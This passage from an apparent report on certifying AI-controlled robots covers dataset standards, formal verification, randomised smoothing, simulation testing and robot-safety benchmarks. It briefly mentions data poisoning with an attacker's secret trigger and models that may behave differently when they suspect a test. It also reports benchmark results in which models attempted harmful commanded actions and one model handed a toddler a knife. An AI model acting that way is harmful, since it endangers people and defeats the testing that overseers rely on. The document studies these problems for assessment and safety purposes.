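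Progress on the draft has been slow. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. The standard will apply to any AI technology, so someone will have to define "representative" for the postures, lighting and pallet trucks in a robot's training data.

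ISO is developing a standard specific to robots, ISO 26264-1, *Humanoid robot datasets*. Its stated scope is the whole life of a dataset, from planning to decommissioning, including quality, security and privacy. It covers humanoids on wheels as well as on legs, and balloting on the committee draft began on 30 June 2026. The maker of the warehouse robot faces the same problems with timing and calibration, although its single-armed robot is not really a humanoid.

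Liu and colleagues, who are helping to draft ISO 26264-1, want every shared dataset to have a "dataset passport". It would describe the robot's body, the task, the scene and the outcome of each recording, how the sensors were aligned, and the dataset's origin, versions and known limitations. They have an interest in promoting their own project, but a recorded arm movement is indeed of little use to another maker who doesn't know the length of the arm or the shape of the gripper. A dataset can have an accurate and complete passport and still be unsuitable for a particular robot.

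### Models trained on somebody else's data

Many robot makers start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained, and adapt it with their own examples. The warehouse robot's picking model might build on a model trained on billions of images and texts from the internet. If the supplier does not disclose this data, the robot maker cannot check its relevance or labels, rule out poisoning, or check whether it includes the maker's test images.

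The original training may also leave out knowledge the robot needs. Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark based partly on real injury reports. Every model violated at least 30% of the safety constraints when it had to reason about a robot's physical limits, physics and images together. Further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning about safety improved the results considerably. This improvement suggests that general training data cannot replace examples chosen with safety in mind, although newer models may do better and the benchmark tests understanding rather than movement.

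The maker can solve the leakage problem by taking new test images after the supplier has finished training the model and keeping them private. The maker can also record the model's version and checksum, and ask the supplier to describe the data and report any changes. Poisoning is harder to deal with, because tests are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

It is unclear how the AI Act's data rules apply when a robot maker adapts a foundation model that a supplier trained on its own data. For systems developed without training, only the test data must meet the criteria. The maker can hardly claim this exception, since the model got its abilities through training. But a strict reading would oblige the maker to vouch for data that only the supplier can see. The delegated acts for machinery could settle this by requiring suppliers to give the necessary evidence directly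 to the notified body, which would also protect their trade secrets.

Until then, the consequences of undisclosed training data depend on what the model does. Such data is tolerable in a picking model that works behind an independent guard, because the guard limits the arm whatever the model has learned. If the model is a person detector that triggers the robot's stop, the assessor has only the maker's own data and the test results to go on, and no realistic number of test images could show that the detector misses fewer than one person in ten million.

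## Proving and estimating the robustness of a model

A mathematical proof of robustness can cover far more images than anyone could test, and researchers can already produce such proofs for some large neural networks. But most of these proofs concern small changes to pixels, and a worker crouching or a low sun behind a loading dock changes the image much more than that.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

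A claim of robustness has two parts, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025): which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which changes it has to withstand. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formal version. For a model f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ that every acceptable output has, the model is robust if

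ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

For the person detector, X could be a set of images close to one photo of a worker 3 metres away, and the property could be that the detector marks the worker with a confidence above 0.5. Researchers have mostly studied sets in which each pixel value may differ from its value in the original photo by at most a small amount ε.

The same detector can be provably robust for one choice of X and certain to fail for another. Suppose the camera delivers 640 × 480 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 921,600 values on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value may move up or down by one step, X contains up to 3^921,600 images, a number with about 440,000 digits. Yet none of them shows the worker crouching, or even one pixel further to the left, because shifting a dark sleeve in front of a white shelf would change the values at its edge by perhaps 200 steps.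 If every value may instead move by 128 steps, X includes a uniformly grey image, in which no detector could find anyone.

The statement is also local, since it concerns one photo. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, notes in its robustness guideline that such guarantees do not extend to other samples, and recommends checking global robustness as well. For the detector, a global statement would require defining every valid image of a worker, and nobody knows how to write that specification.

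### Bounding every possible output

Formal verification takes a model's parameters, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set for which the property fails), or no answer.

The basic technique calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the detector computes a score 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3 for every image in the set. The score is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the detector reports a person whenever the score exceeds 0.4, this proves that it will report one for every image in the set, without running it on any of them.

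A real network has many layers, and the ranges tend to get wider than they should. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but range arithmetic treats the two results as unrelated and gives −4 to 4. Better methods track how each value depends on the original input. If the range is still too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Every split can double the number of cases, so the verifier runs out of time on hard problems.

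Memory is another limit. A single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes just to store its internal numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks by splitting these numbers between two graphics processors, without changing the bounds.

An annual competition tracks the progress of verification tools. Its main track had 16 groups of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. The table gives its results for five groups that involve images.

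| Network | Size | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, recognises objects in photos | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO, finds objects in an image | Input of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
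| Indoor object recognisers, camera moves slightly | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Some of these 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so the network's 138 million parameters can make the result look stronger than it is. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports bounds for a VGG-16 network with 13.6 million neurons, but a bound can be too wide to prove anything useful.

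The simplified YOLO network is the most similar to the person detector. The proof must show that at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object, which the warehouse robot needs in order to stop. However, its input has less than a hundredth as many pixels as the robot's camera image. The transformers are more like the picking model, since vision-language-action models use the same type of network, but with billions of parameters instead of 70,000. A proof for the complete picking model is not currently feasible.

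Engineers can train networks in ways that make robustness easier to prove, but this reduces accuracy. In one set of competition networks, which sort small photos into ten classes, a network trained for changes of up to two brightness steps classified 83.5% of the test photos correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For the same design trained for changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Making a person detector easier to verify would not be worthwhile if it then missed more people in ordinary images.

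Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. The competition could hardly check these proofs, because the organisers of that group of problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples. An assessor should therefore ask for agreement between two independent verifiers, or for a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal.

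Rounding differences between hardware can also make the same network give different results for inputs near the boundary between two answers. If the maker compresses the detector to make it run faster on the robot, a proof about the original doesn't apply to the compressed version.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works for larger models because it needs only their answers, not their internal numbers. The maker takes a camera image, creates many copies with random noise added to every pixel value, and runs the model on all of them. The most frequent answer wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change to the image smaller than a radius R can alter the winner:

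R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The winning answer's share of the votes is at least pA, and the runner-up's share is at most pB. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it gives 2.33 and −2.33, so

R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58.

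To compare a changed image with this radius, engineers square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. Changing a single value by 0.58 would use up the whole radius. If all 921,600 values of the robot's camera image change equally, the radius allows a change of only about 0.15 of a brightness step per value. A lamp that makes the whole image one step brighter causes a total change of about 3.8, more than six times the radius. Noise seven times as strong would make the radius large enough if the vote shares stayed the same, but they would change because the noise would hide the worker.

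The votes also take a lot of computing, because the maker has to estimate the true shares from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all give the same answer, the maker can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. At 30 camera images per second, the detector would then have to run more than 20,000 times every second. Any delay this causes adds to the distance at which the robot has to stop. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it would not apply if the maker installed the ordinary detector to save time.

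### Estimating how often changes cause a miss

A proof of robustness fails if the model gets a single image in the set wrong. Statistical tools instead estimate the share it gets wrong, which is closer to how engineers think about failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes two such tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA.

RoMA starts from one image that the model classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies of it, each within a stated limit. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. A statistical test then checks whether these values follow a bell curve, after a transformation if necessary. If they do, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence would exceed a chosen threshold.

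Suppose the detector's confidence in "no person" averages 0.20 over 1,000 changed images, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 is then five standard deviations above the mean, and fitting a bell curve gives an estimated failure rate of about one in 3.5 million. This estimate relies on the tail of the curve, where the sample has almost no data. If one change in 100,000 produces a reflection that blinds the detector, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99 times out of 100, and the true failure rate will be about 35 times the estimate.

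Tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons, provide some evidence that the method works. Its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But those networks have only five inputs, while the warehouse camera supplies 921,600. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve sometimes doesn't fit, for example when testers put random typing errors into a language model's input. The estimates were still accurate to 0.17 percentage points in that case, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

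gRoMA repeats the procedure for randomly chosen images of one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then calculates a margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, the margin for n images is

√(ln 100 / (2n)).

With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, but the detector is allowed to miss only one person in ten million. Reducing the margin to that level would take about 230 trillion images. If no failures occur, other formulas require fewer, but still tens of millions of independent trials.

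gRoMA examines only images that the model already classifies correctly. If the detector overlooks a kneeling worker in the unchanged photo, gRoMA leaves that photo out of its calculation. The maker therefore has to add the ordinary miss rate to gRoMA's result, and the ordinary miss rate is probably the larger of the two for the warehouse robot.

### From pixels to changes in the warehouse

None of these pixel-based guarantees covers a crouching worker, glare or a half-hidden arm. To prove that a model is robust to a physical change, engineers first have to describe the change mathematically. According to AESIA's guideline, a formal method needs a function that applies the disturbance, with a parameter that varies within limits. The guideline mentions brightness, rotation, vibration, blur and drops of liquid on the lens.

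Brightness is the easiest of these. The maker can multiply every pixel value by c, the strength of the light, and ask for a proof that the detector finds the worker for all c between 0.7 and 1.3. This set of images can include much larger changes than one brightness step per pixel and still be easier to check, because it has one dimension instead of 921,600. Glare is harder because it depends on the position of the light, the lens and every shiny surface in the aisle.

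The indoor object recognisers in the competition table were an attempt to deal with camera movement. Researchers used a dense three-dimensional map of each scene to calculate how every pixel changes as the camera moves, and the verifiers then checked whether the network still recognised the object. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but typical movements were only a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A camera on a wheeled robot shakes far more than that whenever the robot crosses a joint in the floor. Other work by some of the same researchers applies smoothing to camera motion, so that the certified radius measures camera movement instead of changes in pixel values.

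A more ambitious method feeds the network pictures from an image generator. In one group of competition problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, using four other numbers to control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both networks as one and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of these five inputs within small ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

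This method could in principle be applied to the crouching worker. A generator could have one setting for posture, from upright to kneeling, and another for how much of the body a shelf hides. The verifier would then search for combinations of the two that the detector misses. But the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator has never learned to draw a dark jacket in dim light, the proof leaves out the most dangerous case. The assessor would have to compare the generator's pictures with real photos, and those photos would again have to be representative. Even so, a counterexample would be useful, because the maker could re-create the scene with a real person and see whether the detector fails there too.

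### How robot models cope with changed scenes

For vision-language-action models, researchers have to rely on experiments. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues tested models that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, while varying seven conditions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the models were especially sensitive to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A knock that tilts the warehouse robot's camera could therefore cause more failures than a dimming lamp.

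Changing the wording of instructions had little effect, but this is worrying because further tests indicated that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found much the same in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), where models with over 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some models still reached for the usual place when the researchers replaced the target object or gave a nonsense instruction.

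A robot that always fetches the blue box will pass any test that only rewords "fetch the blue box". Its output is stable, but unacceptable when somebody asks for the red one. The property ψ must therefore require the right box for each instruction, and the test needs pairs of instructions that call for different movements in the same scene. The figures from both studies show that a high score in familiar scenes is weak evidence of robustness. They do not predict how often a particular robot will fail in a particular aisle, because both studies used simulation and newer models may do better.

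Deliberate changes differ from random ones because an attacker searches for the worst case. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes attacks on perception, planning and action, some of which use altered physical objects. RoMA's estimates assume random changes, so they do not apply to such attacks. Proofs and smoothing do apply, but only within the small sets they cover.

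### What the standards require

The main international series on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that describes the methods of assessment. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no person detector could satisfy. Part 2, published in 2023, is a methodology for formal methods. It uses four criteria:

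| Criterion | Question for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does the detector keep finding the worker as the light changes? |
| Sensitivity | How much does its distance estimate vary when the image changes a little? |
| Relevance | Does it react to the worker or to the yellow line beside the worker? |
| Reachability | Can the robot's own sequence of movements bring it into a dangerous position? |

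Reachability matters most for the complete robot, because each movement changes what the camera records next. A planned Part 3 should add tests and metrics.

The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, for the AI Act. AESIA expects it to become the main reference in this field, but in December 2025 described it as still under development. Like the Act, it has to cover every kind of high-risk AI, from robots to software that ranks job applicants, so it is unlikely to set a limit on how often a robot may fail to detect a pedestrian.

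AESIA's own guideline is not binding, but it tells makers more about what to do. They should choose metrics that fit the intended purpose, set minimum acceptable values, plan experiments and document the results. If the system cannot maintain those values, there must be a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down. In one example, the maker of a program that identifies false police reports replaces 5% of the words at random and checks whether the classification changes. The guideline doesn't explain why 5% is the right amount or say how many changes would be too many.

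Neither the published documents nor Article 15 of the AI Act, which contains the robustness requirement, set a numerical threshold that a person detector must reach. Certifiers have long been cautious. TÜV Austria and the University of Linz presented an audit catalogue for machine learning in 2021. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues limited it to low-risk applications and judged that autonomous robots in shared workspaces were "still some time away from certification".

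### Who should set the threshold

Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide, before anyone tests a system, what failure probability is permitted and which changes the system must withstand. The maker would then use RoMA and gRoMA to show that the failure rate stays below the limit. Their best argument is that a certificate has no clear meaning without a published limit, and that a fixed limit lets anyone repeat the test and confirm or refute the result. They also argue that developers should not decide alone how many failures are acceptable, because that is a value judgement. Aviation has such a limit, set at one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

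Tamponi and colleagues emphasise how much the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. A threshold set for a bright warehouse could be meaningless in a cold store where the robot's lenses mist over. They propose general standards for terms and principles, specific standards for each field, and a collection of test methods that makers and researchers keep up to date. This system would adapt more easily to new technology, but it leaves makers more room to choose a test that their product passes.

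The best solution is probably to set an overall limit on the failure rate and derive the limits for individual conditions from the place of use. Machinery standards already set such overall limits through performance levels, and there is no good reason to let the maker of a learned detector choose a more lenient one. To relate the individual conditions to the overall limit, Levy and Perl weight the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs and require the sum to stay below the limit.

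Suppose the detector is allowed to miss one person in ten million overall, and 2% of approaches involve glare. Even if it never missed anyone in other conditions, it could miss at most one person in 200,000 under glare. In a warehouse whose loading dock faces the evening sun, glare might affect 20% of approaches, and the limit would then be one in two million. The detector would therefore have to pass a stricter glare test in that warehouse, even though the permitted risk to workers is the same.

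The authority, or a standard for person detection, would still have to prescribe a minimum list of conditions. Otherwise a maker could pass by leaving out the difficult ones. Levy and Perl's procedure has this weakness because it allows the maker to narrow the set of changes until the bell curve fits, as long as the certificate identifies the conditions it no longer covers. If glare spoils the fit, the maker could obtain a certificate that excludes glare, and the robot would then have to recognise glare in service and stop or slow down whenever it occurs.

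## Testing the complete robot in simulation and in real trials

The warehouse robot could fail to stop in time even if its person detector never missed anyone. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its brakes engage 0.4 seconds after the camera records a worker. It travels 0.6 metres before it starts to slow down. If the brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 0.56 metres and stops after about 1.2 metres in total. With a heavy load on a dusty floor, the brakes may slow it only half as quickly, which increases the total to about 1.7 metres. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead and freezes, the robot stops in time with the stronger braking but hits the worker with the weaker braking.

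### What the rest of the robot adds

The same model can do well or badly depending on how engineers connect it to the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells datasets. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test when it controlled the movements from camera images. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test. The engineers also had to adjust for the model's slow responses.

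Feedback and memory also affect performance. Tests on RoboColiseum, a simulated platform, compared a full control system with versions that each lacked one part. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article, removing feedback on how far each movement had strayed from the plan cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from about 33 to 58 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, the system put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placing movement.

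Timing errors also cause failures. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds when locating moments such as when to stop pouring coffee. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so a model with errors of this size should not decide when the robot brakes for people.

Hardware also changes with age. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore list worn parts, drifting sensors and degraded motors among the causes of declining performance. And people react to robots. A worker may step aside just as the robot swerves the same way. A test on recorded images can't reveal this because the people in the recordings don't respond to the robot.

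### From a hazard to a set of test runs

Scenario testing starts from the list of hazards. One hazard for the warehouse robot is hitting a worker who comes out from behind a shelf. The tester turns this into a scenario by defining where the robot and the worker start, how the worker moves and what counts as a failure. It helps to define a near miss as well as a collision. For example, a near miss could mean that the robot is still moving when the worker is less than half a metre away.

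The tester then varies the scenario. The worker may walk or run, push a cart or carry a box, and appear 1 or 4 metres ahead. The tester also varies the robot's load, the floor, the light and the delay in the control system. If the tester draws these values in the proportions expected in the real warehouse, the failure rate over 10,000 simulated runs estimates how often the robot would fail there.

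Random runs are a slow way to find rare problems, so the tester also uses a program to search for them. The program scores each run by the smallest gap between robot and worker, and changes the conditions step by step to make that gap smaller. It may find, for example, that the robot hits a worker pushing a cart when the load is heavy and the camera faces a bright doorway. If 50 of 1,000 searched runs end in a collision, that doesn't mean the collision rate in the warehouse is 5%, because the program chose conditions that bring the robot closer to the worker. The tester therefore has to keep the results of searched runs separate from those of random runs.

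Next, the tester repeats some of the runs on the real robot. These should include a random sample, to check the simulator's general accuracy, and the worst cases from the search, to see whether they also happen outside the simulator. A soft dummy on a motorised rail can take the worker's place and move in at the same moment and speed every time. If the robot touches the dummy, the tester can measure the force with the device that installers use to check contact limits. A dummy doesn't dodge or panic, so the tester also needs trials with people, at low speed and behind a conventional guard.

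Like the detector's miss rate, the results apply only to the setting tested. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore recommend limiting certificates to specific settings, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock.

### Checking the simulator

According to the same white paper, there is no globally recognised way to show that behaviour learned in simulation will carry over safely to a real robot. The difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap. Until there is an agreed method, the maker has to measure this gap for each robot and each use.

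The maker can first compare the simulator with the real robot on individual measurements, such as braking distance on the real floor with different loads, the delay from camera to brakes and the noise in the images. It can then compare whole runs with the same starting positions and movements in both. Matching outcomes don't prove that the simulator is accurate. If the simulated brakes are too strong and the simulated delay is too long, the two errors may cancel out at 1.5 metres per second, but at a higher speed the simulated robot will stop in a shorter distance than the real one, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

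Some hazards are missing from a simulator altogether. The objects in LIBERO, the simulated tasks for robot arms mentioned earlier, are rigid and have no temperature, contents or damage. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a safety benchmark built in LIBERO, therefore had to leave out hazards such as chemical burns, gas leaks and burning clothes. *SayDo* (2026), another benchmark, gets around part of this problem by attaching labels to objects. A simulated liquid can be labelled as a particular substance, and pouring it passes the label to the new container. A program can then detect that a dangerous substance has ended up in the wrong place, but the labels don't simulate physical behaviour such as splashing. The maker of the warehouse robot should list what its simulator omits, such as cartons that collapse when the gripper squeezes them, and test those hazards on hardware.

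### Combining simulated and real runs

Paired runs can make an estimate more precise as well as test the simulator. Suppose the maker wants to know how often the warehouse robot successfully fetches a box. The maker runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and on hardware, with these invented results.

| | Real robot succeeds | Real robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot succeeds | 78 | 8 |
| Simulated robot fails | 2 | 12 |

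The real robot succeeded 80 times. On its own, this gives a success rate of 80% with a 95% margin of error of about 7.8 percentage points. The maker also has 10,000 other simulated runs, in which the robot succeeded 85% of the time. The pairs show that the simulator is too optimistic by 6 points, since it produced 86 successes where the real robot had 80. The corrected estimate is

real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs,

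or 85% − 6% = 79%. Its margin depends almost entirely on how much the difference varies from pair to pair, and comes to about 6.1 points. The maker would need about 164 real runs to get the same precision from hardware alone, so the simulator has saved 64 of them.

The benefit of adding simulated runs depends on how often the simulator and the real trials agree about individual runs. If they disagreed in 25 of the 100 pairs instead of ten, the margin of error would grow to nearly 10 percentage points, and the maker would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. Statisticians can avoid this loss of precision by giving the simulated results less weight when agreement is poor. But a simulator with the right average success rate doesn't improve precision if it fails in the wrong scenarios.

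### How many runs a rare failure needs

The pairing method works for fetching boxes because failures are common. The person detector, by contrast, may miss only one approaching person in ten million if the stop has to meet performance level d without another sensor. If each approach has a probability p of a miss and the approaches are independent, the probability of no miss in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

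n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n approaches without a miss, the maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound to ten approaches per hour, day and night.

| Miss rate to be shown | Approaches without a miss | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
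| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | about 340 years | 125 days |

If the detector misses one person during testing, the required total rises to about 47 million approaches. Retraining the detector resets the count to zero unless the maker can show that the new version is at least as good in every respect that matters.

A large fleet's approaches are not independent, so the last row is harder to reach than the fleet's size suggests. The robots meet the same staff in the same aisles thousands of times, and repeated images add little information. Somebody also has to notice each miss. The maker could let a laser scanner control all stopping, run the learned detector alongside it with no control over the robot, and log every person the scanner registers but the detector misses. This protects the staff during the test, but it would not count people whom both sensors miss.

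Simulation can make so many trials practical. If a simulated approach takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers running in real time can finish 30 million of them in three and a half days. Rare-event methods need far fewer simulations. Importance sampling, the best known of these methods, simulates dangerous conditions much more often than they occur and then corrects for this in the calculation.

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 approaches, the worker is kneeling in dim light and wearing dark clothes, and that the detector misses one in 200 of these workers. This combination alone causes one miss in 20 million approaches, half the allowance. The maker would have to simulate about 2 billion ordinary approaches to observe 100 of these misses, enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%. If it simulates only kneeling workers in dark clothes and dim light, it needs about 20,000 runs for 100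 misses. It then multiplies the miss rate in those runs, one in 200, by how often such approaches occur, one in 100,000.

The calculation needs 100,000 times fewer runs, but it depends on the maker knowing how often the combination occurs. If the combination actually occurs in one approach in 20,000, the misses it causes are two and a half times the total allowance. The method also does not cover dangerous combinations nobody thought of, so the maker still has to simulate ordinary approaches to look for them.

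A second method, called splitting, doesn't require knowing the dangerous combination in advance. It divides the path to an accident into stages, such as a gap below 2 metres, a gap below 1 metre and then contact, and starts many new runs from those that reach each stage. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, seven stages of 1,000 runs each can estimate a probability of one in ten million. Splitting suits failures that develop gradually, such as skidding. It is less useful when a detector finds a worker in every image until a reflection causes it to miss the worker, because no earlier stage shows that the failure is coming.

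Both methods also assume that the simulator reproduces failures accurately. Suppose the maker runs 1,000 pairs and never finds a case in which the simulated robot stops and the real one doesn't. By the same formula, such cases could still occur in up to about three of every 1,000 pairs, which is 30,000 times the allowance. More simulation cannot reduce that figure. Rare-event simulation is therefore useful for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of a robot, but at present it cannot replace the independent scanner as the reason to believe that the robot will stop.

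### What success rates leave out

Robot models have improved quickly in 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and finds that the best model for each task now completes 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. A score from the summer may therefore greatly underestimate a current model, but a model that just meets the 80% threshold still fails one time in five.

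*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. In a pilot on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 used this model to move its arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the work. The robot took metal brackets from bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

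The same report notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. If the 96% means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to over 99%. If it means 960 in 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%. Success rates in the laboratory also varied greatly between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

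In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The usual formula for a 95% interval,

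0.61 ± 1.96 · √(0.61 · 0.39 / 100),

gives a range from about 51% to 71%. The average conceals large differences, because the model succeeded every time on three tasks and in only 31 of the 70 episodes on the other seven. Even ten successes out of ten leave room for a failure rate of up to 26% on that task.

Both headline figures measure task completion, not injuries or near misses. At Mercedes-Benz, success means the brackets ended up in the right places. In the simulated tests, it means, for example, that a dish rests in the dishwasher rack and the robot's hands are away from it. These tests come closest to measuring safety in the pouring tasks, which limit spilled water, and in a walking task, where every model reached the goal without moving a package.

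An assessor of the warehouse robot would need other numbers from the same trials: how many hours people spent within its reach, how close it came to them while moving, how often a guard had to stop it, and the number of contacts and the measured force of each. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than injuries, so a trial of realistic length can show whether their rate is falling.

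### Testing whether a robot recognises danger

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions can also hurt someone by doing exactly what it is told. If a worker tells the warehouse robot to push a cart out of the way, it should notice a colleague kneeling behind the cart. Several new benchmarks test this kind of judgement.

RoboHarm, a test from the evaluation group Robocurve, uses a real two-armed robot and five harmful instructions, including stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and mixing bleach with ammonia. Each of three models received each instruction 20 times. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97% of trials and refused in 2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted it in 80% and refused in 20%. MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model, never refused but completed only 6% of the harmful tasks.

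Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. That model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused one of the five instructions all 20 times and never refused the other four. Twenty repetitions show clearly how a model responds to each instruction, but five instructions are far too few to predict how it would respond to a sixth. MolmoAct2 did little harm only because it was clumsy, and a more capable successor would not be.

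*Look Before You Jump In* tests models on instructions whose danger depends on the scene as well as the wording. Its 91 hazardous scenes come from insurance surveys and safety standards, including the British system for rating hazards in housing. Each scene has one plain instruction and three rewritten ones that hide the harmful request or give it an everyday reason. A program checks the positions of the simulated objects to decide whether harm occurred, so a model cannot pass just by describing the danger well. The benchmark also includes 12 safe scenes to catch models that refuse everything. That is a small sample, so a model that wrongly refused one safe request in five would still have a 7% chance of completing all 12.

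*SayDo* also records whether a model noticed the hazard before acting, which helps engineers choose a remedy. A model that missed the hazard may need better images or training, while one that noticed it and continued needs different rules. The benchmark also checks the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, because a model that suspects a test might behave differently in normal use.

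A model's good answers in text are weak evidence that it will control a robot safely. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first by describing each situation in text and then by having the models control a simulated robot in it. The models nearly always responded well to the descriptions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often such failures would happen in homes.

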